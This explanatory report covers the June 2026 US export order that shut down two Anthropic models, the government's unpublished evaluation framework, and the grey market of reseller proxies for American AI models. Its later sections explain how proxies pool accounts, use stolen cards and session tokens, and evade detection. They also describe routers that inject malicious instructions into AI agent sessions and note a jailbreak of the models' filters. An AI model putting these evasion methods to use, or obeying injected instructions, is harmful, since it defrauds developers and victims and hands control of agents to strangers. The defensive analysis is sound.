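On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### From a voluntary scheme to a shutdown

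Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed a much milder order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409; White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for showing the strongest models to the government before release. The government and the developer would then jointly choose "trusted partners" to receive a model before the public did. The order also told agencies to help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks use these models for defence, where appropriate.

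According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, the president had dropped an earlier plan for a 90-day review after industry leaders objected that it would slow American companies relative to China. The final order allows up to 30 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that developers may decline to take part and that the review may be too short to find the risks. Federal systems that hold sensitive details of many companies' models would also attract attackers.

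Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June, three days after the two models launched and shortly after the government learned of the Amazon bypass. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, says Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties in the letter without explaining why the restrictions were necessary. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, some of whom were presumably needed to fix the problem. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), part of a lawsuit over government records, says Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, while Anthropic says the order took effect immediately.

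The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, sent Commerce twelve questions, including when it first raised its concerns and whether it gave Anthropic a chance to address them (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

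The government was worried that Fable's filters had failed, but it restricted users by nationality, which didn't address that problem very well. An American criminal who knew the bypass could legally have kept using Fable, while a Canadian who had never heard of it could not.

### A list of partners, and then no list

A second letter, on 26 June, removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) counts more than 100 US institutions on the list, including major companies and government agencies. The letter did not restore access to Fable 5. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

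This letter was much easier to obey because Anthropic could check whether a customer was on a list of organisations, whereas it had never asked most of its users for a passport.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. The reason, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), was a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Diversion means that a controlled item reaches someone the government would not have approved. On the same day, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

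Some users did not regain access to Mythos when the licence requirement ended. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it had restored access for some US organisations and was still coordinating with the government about the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad. The administration had worried that Mythos had gone to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company. The government therefore kept a good deal of influence over who could use Mythos, even after it gave up the legal power it had used to decide this.

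### How a prompt became an export

The order rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a part of the Commerce Department, enforces. These rules cover *dual-use* items, meaning civilian goods, software and know-how that also have military uses. The theory behind the order has several steps, and it needs all of them:

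1. BIS can tell a single company, privately and in writing, that it now needs a licence for certain exports. This is an *"is informed" letter*. It takes effect at once, without public notice or comment.
2. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows such a letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, which include China, Russia and Venezuela.
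3. Section 4817(b)(1) of the US Code, part of the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.
4. An AI model is "technology" in the legal sense, which is roughly information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item.
5. Letting a foreigner use the model "releases" that technology. A release abroad is an export. A release to a foreign national inside the United States is a *deemed export*, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country.

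The first step, a letter from Commerce, is routine. The department has regularly sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letters are also quick because they skip some of the usual checks. BIS Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that they don't need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence application involves (S&P Global, 2026).

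The second step is harder to reconcile with what Commerce did. The provision concerns military intelligence in a few countries, while the letter covered every foreign national. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the risk from foreign intelligence services has a factual basis, given how well these models hack, but finds no precedent for using that risk to justify a worldwide rule. On the third step, the four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the public notice and interagency process that the Act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. The fourth step requires a controlled item that the model helps someone develop or use, and the letter named none.

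Most of the argument is about the fifth step. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines what BIS has meant by "release". In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. Fable's users never see its weights, design or source code.

Commerce's best reply is probably that distillation can transfer a model's abilities through its answers alone. The essay compares this with *object code*, the version of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can, with great effort, reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreign national in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is fair but doesn't settle the question. Distillation takes very large numbers of questions,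 so it might justify a limit on bulk use by foreign companies, but it hardly justifies banning one person from asking for help with a spreadsheet.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separated three things that Commerce might have been trying to control, and they differ a lot in how well export law supports them:

| What Commerce would control | Whom this would affect | Fit with export law |
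|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anthropic staff who are neither citizens nor permanent residents | Good, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers, such as attack code | Foreign users who get such answers | Arguable, because an answer may be information needed to use a controlled item |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Doubtful, because remote use of software has not traditionally counted as an export |

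The letter attempted the third. If Fable's filters worked, few foreign users would have received dangerous answers even without a ban, so a complete ban makes sense only if the filters were inadequate. The government published no evidence on whether they were. Kessler told the committee that the decision was "based on our evaluation of the risks" and said that CAISI makes such assessments for Commerce. By Anthropic's account, however, CAISI had judged the filters favourably.

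### Earlier opinions, a bill and a lawsuit

BIS had taken the opposite view of remote access in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. These treated using software on someone else's servers as outside export control, as long as the user received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown reports that companies have relied widely on the opinions and that the opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent the letters.

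The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS power over foreign remote access to controlled technology. The bill was still pending in June. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have this power. The bill is good evidence of what the House believed but weaker evidence of what the 2018 Act means, because Congress also passes laws to settle doubts.

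On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington and asked the judge to cancel the order. The company also pointed out in its complaint that US sanctions law protects "informational materials" from trade restrictions, a category that might include a model's answers. It dropped the case once access returned, so the court did not settle the question. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can act "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

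So no judge ruled on whether using a model from abroad is an export, and Commerce can make the same argument again. Kessler told the House committee that BIS can restrict a model's spread if its developer ignores the voluntary route. Section 3(c) of the executive order, the clause against mandatory licensing, does little to prevent such restrictions because it doesn't take away powers that Commerce claims under other laws.

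### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US government had tried to bring AI models under export control before. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, limited how many advanced chips each country could buy and created a new control category for model weights. It did not control the use of a model that stays on its developer's servers.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls this the difference between possession and access. The Diffusion Rule would have applied when a company copied a closed model to a data centre abroad, for example, but not when a French customer used Fable over the internet. The rule did not cover open-weight models, since nobody can practically contain a file after its publication.

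Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, which it said would have "stifled American innovation". It is less clear whether the rule was formally rescinded. Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review describe it as rescinded, while Mayer Brown and Reddie describe a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, it has no practical effect. The administration promised a replacement, and Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes several forms it might take, most of them about chips.

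A rule on exporting model weights guards against the more serious risk, because a copy that has left the country cannot be recalled, whereas a provider can cut off a customer's access in minutes. But such a rule would not have helped in June, when the fear was that people would misuse the model through the ordinary chat window and API while the weights stayed where they were. The Trump administration had dropped a public rule that was too narrow to address this, and thirteen months later it replaced that rule with a private letter that was far too broad.

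### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

Before releasing the GPT-5.6 series, OpenAI showed the government its plans and the models' abilities. On 26 June, at the government's request, it limited the release to "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government" (OpenAI, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). In OpenAI's own tests, Sol, the strongest version, fell below the company's top threshold for cyber risk, though it was competitive with Mythos Preview on one benchmark of writing exploits.

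OpenAI cooperated, but wrote that this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from defenders and others who needed them. It called the limited release the strongest path to a wider one within weeks. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) gave the release date as 9 July, 13 days after the limited release began.

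As far as is publicly known, no letter forced OpenAI to wait. But the request came two weeks after Anthropic had lost its two best products, and OpenAI would have been rash to refuse it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the limited release, concluded that a voluntary testing programme had become involuntary preapproval. Its author had predicted this when the president signed the order.

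### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework on time, at the beginning of August, but declined to publish it. An unnamed official acknowledged that it was not classified but said this didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August.

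Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended or heard about those meetings. By the account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework works roughly like this:

- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either.
- It excludes open models, and nothing in it restricts them after release.
- During the review of up to 30 days, the developer limits its own employees' access to the model, stores it in a high-security environment, and keeps detailed logs of who uses it.
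- Officials from several agencies take part in the review.
- The government would like to see models close to their final form rather than early versions.

The storage and logging rules are sensible, because those controls seem to have been missing when the Discord group reached Mythos Preview in April. The preference for nearly finished models also helps with a problem in CAISI's testing, which often uses a version with fewer safeguards than customers get. A nearly finished model is more likely to have the filters customers will get, though nobody outside the scheme can tell whether reviewers test the filters too.

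Excluding open models is the framework's biggest gap, because reviewing them could make a difference only before release. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported a day later that the administration was considering whether to extend the framework to open models.

Neither the government nor Anthropic has published the names of the organisations approved on 26 June or the criteria for choosing them. Anthropic described them as organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". OpenAI's partner list is also private. Axios could not establish which partners would get early access under the new framework, or whether foreign governments could qualify.

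Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation and the non-profit Protect Democracy have both sought to make the framework public through Freedom of Information Act requests. Protect Democracy asked four agencies on 7 August for the text, the participants and the legal basis, and sued on 1 September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. The voluntary accord that six companies signed in September spells out what the companies must do, but the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* objects that it leaves unclear when, how and on what grounds the government may step in.

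### Should a government be able to do this?

Nearly everyone in this dispute thinks the government should have some power to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic wrote on the night of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued the same in an essay days before, provided that outside assessors found the risk unacceptable and the law guarded against political favouritism. Even *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that strongly opposes the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

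There is also a decent case for acting quickly. When a report arrives that a model's filters have failed, officials can't know in the first few hours whether the flaw is trivial or catastrophic. They can write a letter in an afternoon, while a public rule would take months. If the jailbreak had been as serious as Sacks claimed, 19 days without Fable would have been a minor loss by comparison.

But this justifies only a short pause, and the letter applied "until further notice". It gave no criteria for lifting the ban, and Anthropic didn't know exactly what it had to fix. The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress grant a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override. Such a statute could let the government act on the same Friday evening and then require it to produce its evidence within, say, a week.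 Anthropic's objection to the standard is harder to answer. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak is enough for a recall, no frontier developer could release anything, because every safeguard now in use has narrow jailbreaks.

#### Tracking software

R Street argues that export control needs physical goods that officials can track by serial number and inspect in storerooms or on site visits. People use a cloud model through accounts, which they can open with an email address. A user can fake a location with a virtual private network, and an American can forward the answers abroad. A location check also wouldn't flag a foreign-born engineer working in San Francisco.

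R Street's argument is mostly right about June, but it proves less than R Street suggests. Export law already covers know-how that people could email to anyone, and it relies largely on penalties to deter them from doing so. Developers can also check identities when they have time. OpenAI already did so for its latest models, though many identity documents, such as American driving licences, don't normally establish citizenship. American companies also block whole countries themselves, with mixed results.

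The order showed that the government can have a hosted model switched off within hours, but the order could not separate users as the letter demanded. This is a weakness in the law as a way of keeping approved and unapproved users apart, because a control that can only be on or off for everyone will either be too severe to use often or do nothing.

#### Secret criteria

Protect Democracy argues that undisclosed rules disable the usual checks on power, because courts can't review decisions they can't identify and companies left off a list don't know why or what they are missing. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that names the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a trusted partner before an election. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold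 fuels industry concerns* reports a more practical complaint, that companies the White House did not brief may stay out of the voluntary review because they know too little about it.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark. If the government published the exact tests and thresholds, a developer could tune a model to score just below them, and hostile states would learn what American officials fear most. Several critics accept this. One told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Protect Democracy's request leaves out classified material. A government can publish the procedure, as the EU has done. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the AI Act sets out when the EU's AI Office may demand information about a general-purpose model and evaluate it.

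Anthropic had reason to suspect that the order was motivated by a grudge. In February the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the two sides were still in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. Commerce put no such controls on GPT-5.5, although in Anthropic's tests that model could find the same vulnerabilities. But the government soon held back a model from OpenAI, though it had no comparable feud with that company, and it dropped the controls on Anthropic within three weeks. Haste and inexperience explain these facts at least as well as a grudge does. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because the government is withholding the records that would settle it.

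#### Defenders without their tools

The order also cut off the people Mythos was meant to help. Approved US institutions lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and many foreign partners lost it for longer. R Street quotes a security researcher who had read the Amazon findings and found only questions that "normal defenders would ask AI". The researcher added that if the government's aim was national defence, the order had undermined it.

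The government could reply that attackers lost the model as well, and that it put critical infrastructure first when it restored access. The loss was also probably smaller than it sounded. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so Glasswing partners that still had the older Mythos Preview could presumably keep using it, and two weeks is not long for a company with a backlog of flaws to repair. The greater harm is that defenders now have to plan for suddenly losing a tool, and may choose a weaker one that won't be withdrawn.

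Outside the United States this concern is stronger. European officials complained about depending on decisions in Washington, and R Street thinks the episode gives other countries a reason to build their own models. RUSI mentions a group of British companies planning a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and new EU measures to build up European AI. Other countries have turned to open models. Singapore's national programme, for example, builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. No government can switch off a copy that someone else has already downloaded, which suits Singapore, but it also means nobody could recall the model if it proved dangerous.

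## The resale market for access to American models

American AI companies set their own geographical limits long before the June export order. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't offer their main models in mainland China, yet many developers there use Claude every day through reseller proxies, usually for much less than the official price. The low prices also attract buyers in countries with normal access.

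Most of what outsiders know about this market comes from three investigations in 2026. In May, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab published a study of what Chinese developers call "transfer stations" (中转站), based on informal conversations and desk research. Matt Lenhard described the same market in July, and his main source was a thread on a Chinese forum, according to Willison (2026) in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*. Okta, a company that sells login security, studied advertisements on underground forums and messaging apps, examined a few of the services, and analysed sign-up records from an AI video company. None of the three could measure how much of an AI developer's traffic comes from resellers.

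### How a reseller proxy works

A reseller proxy is a server somewhere the developer permits, with a pool of accounts behind it. A sale goes roughly like this:

1. The customer pays the seller, often through a Chinese payment app or in cryptocurrency, and receives a key.
2. The customer's software sends its requests to the seller's server instead of the developer's.
3. The server forwards each request through one of the pooled accounts, and moves to another when the developer bans one.
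4. The developer's model answers, and the server passes the answer back and deducts the use from the customer's balance.

Legitimate companies called routers offer a similar service, giving customers one key for many models and forwarding each request to a company that runs the chosen model. Unlike the resellers, routers have contracts that permit this. Willison notes that the resellers' software is mostly ordinary open-source code for spreading requests over a pool of accounts, so banning it would mainly inconvenience honest users.

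Few people in the Chinese market handle every step of reselling access. Qian describes merchants who register accounts in bulk, services that supply foreign phone numbers, card dealers, programmers who study how the developer detects abuse, the proxies, and smaller shops that buy access wholesale. When the developer shuts down one proxy, the account merchants and customers remain, and Qian thinks a replacement can be running within hours.

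The market is large enough to have price-comparison sites and affiliate programmes. One directory runs a daily lottery for API keys and publishes the draw so entrants can check it wasn't rigged. According to extracts from Lenhard's article posted by the blogger skybrian, the ten busiest proxies that Lenhard tracks together get 3.6 million visits a month. Those visits don't necessarily mean many customers, however. Okta found two services that had accidentally exposed their user counts, and both had fewer than 1,000 users.

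Prices vary, and some published figures are wrong. Qian found that one yuan, about 14 US cents, usually buys a dollar's worth of use. Lenhard cited a package with $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan and put the price at about 13 cents per dollar. A reader on Hacker News pointed out that 425 yuan is about $59, which makes the price less than 2 cents per dollar. Lenhard seems to have divided yuan by dollars without converting. The corrected price implies a discount close to the maximum of 97% that Google's threat analysts found on underground markets, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. Some of those sellers promise a free replacement if the developer bans the account.

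### Where the cheap access comes from

Developers and cloud companies give new customers credit to try their models. Qian describes sellers who register accounts in bulk to collect Anthropic's $5 credit. One service that Okta examined said openly that it pooled accounts with $100 promotional credits from Amazon's cloud and charged customers 5% to 15% of the official price. Another claimed to use startup credits, which can reach $350,000 at Google and $100,000 at Anthropic. On Hacker News, someone who appears to be Lenhard wrote that brokers also buy unused credit from startups and resell it.

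Some sellers buy one subscription and divide it among many customers, each with an hourly allowance. A subscription has a flat fee, while API customers pay for each token, a chunk of text about the length of a short word. The blogger gogoduck912 estimates that heavy use of a $200 monthly Claude subscription would cost thousands of dollars through the API. Sellers also resell other subscribers' unused quota and use discounts meant for companies and universities.

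Some sellers get access through payment fraud. They pay with stolen cards, use their own card and ask the bank to reverse the payment after using the credit, or use a prepaid card with a balance too small to cover the final bill. Qian could not establish how much of the supply comes from stolen cards compared with the milder methods.

*Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes Okta's analysis of data that criminals had collected with malware from 5,871 computers in 162 countries. The data contained thousands of working *session tokens* for technology and AI companies. These small files keep a user logged in, so an attacker who copies one can use the account without the password or the second login step. A security key therefore protects the login page but not a session that is already open on an infected computer, which is a good reason for Anthropic to ask its higher-tier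 cyber customers to use company-controlled devices. Victims are charged for the attacker's use. One software architect received a bill for $25,000, and an organisation lost nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud.

Sellers can get access to a model through another company's chatbot. For example, a shop's customer-service assistant often runs on a commercial model. If the shop hasn't restricted what the assistant will answer, sellers can send their own customers' questions through it, and the shop pays for the answers.

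Criminals also cheat one another. Okta found a seller who charged $40 for an account on the video service and falsely claimed that it would become a paid membership after the free trial. A well-known criminal forum had already banned the seller for defrauding customers.

### What resale does to a certified configuration

Reselling access to a model does not move its weights or safeguard classifiers. Qian writes that the proxy operator, not the American developer, controls inference (running the model) for Chinese users. This claim is too strong if the proxy really forwards requests, because a customer who asks a resold Claude Fable for help with ransomware should get the same block as anyone else.

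The condition on users fails completely, though. The developer sees only the address of the proxy's server, so it can't tell whether a question came from a student in Chengdu or a criminal it has already banned. The proxy also weakens monitoring for patterns across conversations. Suppose a proxy has 1,000 customers and sends each request through one of 50 accounts, chosen at random. An attacker who makes 100 suspicious requests then adds about two to each account, mixed in with other customers' requests. If the developer bans all 50 accounts, it also cuts off 999 innocent customers, and the attacker can move to another proxy the same day.

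Accounts pooled among many customers show unusual activity. A single user rarely asks about tax law in Chinese, Rust code in English and a school essay in the same hour, or works through the night for a week. Hacker News readers suggested looking for signals such as the languages used and the hours of activity per day. These signals are good evidence of resale but do little to identify which customer is dangerous.

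The user also hands every prompt and answer to a stranger. For programmers this includes source code, and sometimes passwords that an AI agent happened to read. Several Chinese developers have said that sellers use cheap access mainly to attract customers and make their real profit from the logs, which other companies can use as training data. Qian calls this unverified and could not establish who buys the logs. Tom's Hardware's report on the study, *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*, says in its opening paragraphs that harvesting prompts for resale helps sellers keep prices low. The study supports only the claim that sellers could do this and that some developers believe they do.

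A proxy can also change the model's answer before passing it on. Xcitium's *Malicious LLM Routers*, a security company's summary of another group's study, reports tests of 428 routing services, 400 of them free. Nine (about 2%) added malicious instructions to AI sessions, and 17 (about 4%) used cloud credentials that the researchers had planted. Most services did neither during the tests, but one malicious instruction is enough to cause harm if an AI agent can run commands on a programmer's computer. The model developer's safety tests don't cover this, because the developer's model never produced the instruction.

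### Which model is answering?

Model substitution is the cheapest way for a seller to cheat. A customer pays for Claude Opus, but the proxy sends the request to a smaller Claude model or a free Chinese one and labels the answer as coming from Opus. The customer may believe they are using a model that its developer tested, but those tests do not apply to the substitute.

The best-known figures come from an audit of 17 proxies by researchers at CISPA, a German research centre for information security. Qian reports that on a medical benchmark, access sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37.00%, compared with 83.82% for the official API. This result covers one model on one test, so it is not an average for the market. A proxy might also score badly because it cuts off long answers or returns errors. Still, a drop of 47 points is hard to explain unless the proxy used a different model for at least some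 of the questions.

Even an individual customer can easily detect a gap that large. Suppose the real model answers 84% of the questions correctly and the substitute 37%. The customer asks 20 questions and rejects the service if 12 or fewer answers are right. By the binomial distribution, the real model would fail this test less than 1% of the time, and the substitute would pass it about 1% of the time.

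A more careful seller would swap the model for only some requests. If the proxy sends one question in ten to the weak model, the expected score falls to about 79% (0.9 × 84 + 0.1 × 37). To have an 80% chance of noticing that drop, with a 5% risk of a false accusation, the customer needs roughly 400 questions. Swapping a model for a slightly weaker one from the same family is about as hard to detect, since many tasks are easy enough for both.

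#### Statistical tests

Researchers have developed tests that don't depend on right and wrong answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed one in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). It relies on the fact that a language model chooses each word partly at random, so the same prompt produces different answers, and each model has its own pattern of likely and unlikely ones. In outline, the test works like this:

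1. The tester picks a set of prompts and sends each one several times to the suspect API and several times to a trusted copy of the model.
2. A formula scores how similar any two answers are as strings of text.
3. The tester compares the similarity of answers within each group with the similarity between the groups. If the two groups come from the same model, there should be little difference.
4. To judge whether the gap is larger than chance would produce, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random groups many times and recalculates it. If only a few of the shuffled gaps are as large as the real one, the two models probably differ.

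With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across the alterations the researchers tried. A test with 25 prompts would need about 250 requests to each of the two models being compared, which is cheap. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the published weights.

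That result is weaker evidence of fraud than it may appear. A company can compress a model to run it more cheaply, or use different settings, and the test will detect the change even if the company named the model honestly. The difference between fraud and compression hardly matters for certification, because a compressed copy isn't the version the developer tested either.

The test is least useful to people who buy from proxies. Anyone can download Llama and run a trusted copy for comparison, but the only trusted copy of Claude is on the official API, and many buyers use a proxy because they can't reach it. Someone with official access could publish sample answers for them, but the developer may update the model, making the answers outdated. A seller who recognised the published prompts could also send those to the real model and use a different one for everything else.

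Technical labels in an answer are an even weaker clue. They sometimes identify the platform that produced the answer, but a proxy can rewrite them. Okta found an example in one service's documentation with a label that pointed to Google's cloud, but none of the answers in Okta's own test had that label.

### Tracing prompts through middlemen

A buyer who can't inspect a middleman's server can plant a secret to find out who reads the prompts. The security company Dragos ran such an experiment from July to November 2026, and Moore (2026) published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks*.

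Researchers sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained traps, such as a unique web address or a working key to an empty Amazon cloud account. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, each trap went into only one request to one provider. If anyone later opened the address or tried the key, the researchers knew which prompt had leaked and by which route. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that they also used error messages and image requests to map about 2,000 routes, hundreds of which included a system they could not identify.

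They found three kinds of leak.

Attackers broke into at least three companies that host models for others. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that the earliest breach dated from mid-July and that none of the three companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest case, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including about 200 keys. Some of these requests had failed before reaching a model, so the attackers were probably copying data at the entrance to the host's system. They tried some of the keys within hours and made tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's cloud with them. They also tried to switch on AI models in the accounts they could open, so stolen prompts can lead to more stolen access.

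Sellers on a marketplace for AI access used its standard logging features to read and keep customers' prompts. Moore established this by sending the same request for the same model through different resellers, with a different secret each time. If only the secret sent through one reseller surfaced, the leak was probably at that reseller and not at the host they all shared.

A Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened the secret web addresses in more than half of the requests that Dragos sent to its models between July and October. They did so for about two-thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. Requests sent through American hosts that resold the laboratory's models led to the same visits. *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes a link that somebody opened from China 24 days after Dragos sent it, and that several other devices opened later.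 Another article, Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, reports that one link turned up in a company's internal chat in China.

The method can miss leaks but rarely produces false positives. A thief who copied a prompt and ignored the bait would leave no trace, so the true number of leaks is probably higher than the experiment found. A visit to a secret address proves that a system outside the expected route had the text, although the visitor may have been a program rather than a person. The sender also can't tell from the traps which model answered. Dragos tested the lawful part of the market, where companies publish privacy policies and have reputations to protect. The proxies in Qian's study are probably no better at keeping prompts private.

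OpenRouter, a large router, acted quickly. On 22 November it said in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. It found no breach of its own systems, told the customers who might be affected, and is adapting the trap method for regular use. As of 1 December it had not named the three providers, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

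ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* relays three hosts' explanations of their own incidents. At one, an AI coding agent had exposed a credential, and an outsider used it to download stored prompts from June and July. At another, an attacker took over a server. The third had misconfigured its routing and sent some customers' requests to the model's developer for more than five months. ENTER.CO says these were the three providers OpenRouter dropped, but OpenRouter has not confirmed this. Prompts can reach strangers even when the host is honest, so a contract with an honest middleman is only partial protection.

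### What the developers do about it, and what it costs

#### Regional blocks and the ownership rule

Anthropic requires a phone number, a foreign card and a matching billing address, and does not accept accounts from mainland China. These rules stop casual users, but determined ones use a proxy service that runs a server in a permitted country and handles the payment. Qian notes that Singapore had the highest Claude use per person in the world in April 2026. Chinese traffic may partly explain this, but the figure is weak evidence of it because Singapore is also a rich city with many technology companies.

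On 5 September 2025 Anthropic barred any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions such as China. The rule applies wherever the company operates, so a Singapore subsidiary that is 60% owned by a Beijing firm would lose access. Previously, Chinese groups could open accounts through foreign subsidiaries.

The ownership rule works only on companies that reveal who owns them, so it does not stop sellers who register accounts under invented names. It also harms safety as well as revenue, because the excluded subsidiaries were identifiable paying customers, and any that now use a proxy have become anonymous.

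Proxies are also illegal under China's own registration rules, but Qian finds that most small ones escape punishment and that Beijing isn't especially motivated to stop developers from using American models. Anthropic therefore can't expect much help from Chinese authorities.

#### Sign-up checks

The open free trial at the AI video company in Okta's study attracted more than 105,000 automated attempts to register from 251 internet addresses, or about 420 per address. Okta's technical post dates the attempts between June 2023 and July 2026, whereas Kirk says they came within one month of this year. The longer period is probably a misprint, but if it is correct, the attack was far less intense.

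Okta recommends asking new users for a passkey and says it has not seen passkeys used in any sign-up fraud that it tracks. That is useful evidence, but Okta sells passkey systems, and fraudsters have had little reason to automate a step that few services require. Okta acknowledges that a passkey won't stop a determined person from opening an account by hand.

Okta also advises replacing permanent API keys with short-lived credentials, as Anthropic does for its cyber customers. These do little against a proxy that owns its accounts, because the proxy can request a new credential when the old one expires.

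Lenhard expects that as the developers add identity checks, sellers will turn to companies that build products on the models, such as the shop with the chatbot. Those companies are usually less able to detect abuse than Anthropic or OpenAI.

#### The fingerprint

Okta briefly reports that Anthropic also built a fingerprinting system to detect account abuse in Asian time zones and track proxies that serve the Chinese market, and that Anthropic would remove it because it had developed other detection methods. A filter that relied on time zones would put many lawful customers under suspicion, because China shares its time zone with Singapore, Taiwan, Malaysia, the Philippines and Western Australia. A seller can also change a computer's clock setting in seconds. In University of Georgia's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, Anthropic spokesperson Michael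 Aciman says the company uses a range of evolving detection systems and has worked to disrupt proxy networks.

#### The seller's sums

A control matters to a seller only to the extent that it changes the profit on an account. Suppose an account costs $2 to create and the seller charges 10% of the official price. The seller breaks even once customers have used $2 ÷ 0.10 = $20 of access at official prices, and profits from any further use before the developer bans the account.

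The table applies this to four kinds of account. The last column adds $30 per account for an identity check, roughly the most that black-market dealers charged for another company's iris scans in a case Qian mentions. The other figures are invented, except for the credit size and subscription price.

| Source of access | Seller's cost | Use before it ends, at official prices | Income at 10% | Profit | Profit with a $30 identity check |
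|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 free credit | $2 | $5 | $0.50 | −$1.50 | −$31.50 |
| $100 promotional credit | $2 | $100 | $10 | $8 | −$22 |
| Account with a stolen card | $2 | $300 | $30 | $28 | −$2 |
| $200 subscription, shared | $202 | $5,000 | $500 | $298 | $268 |

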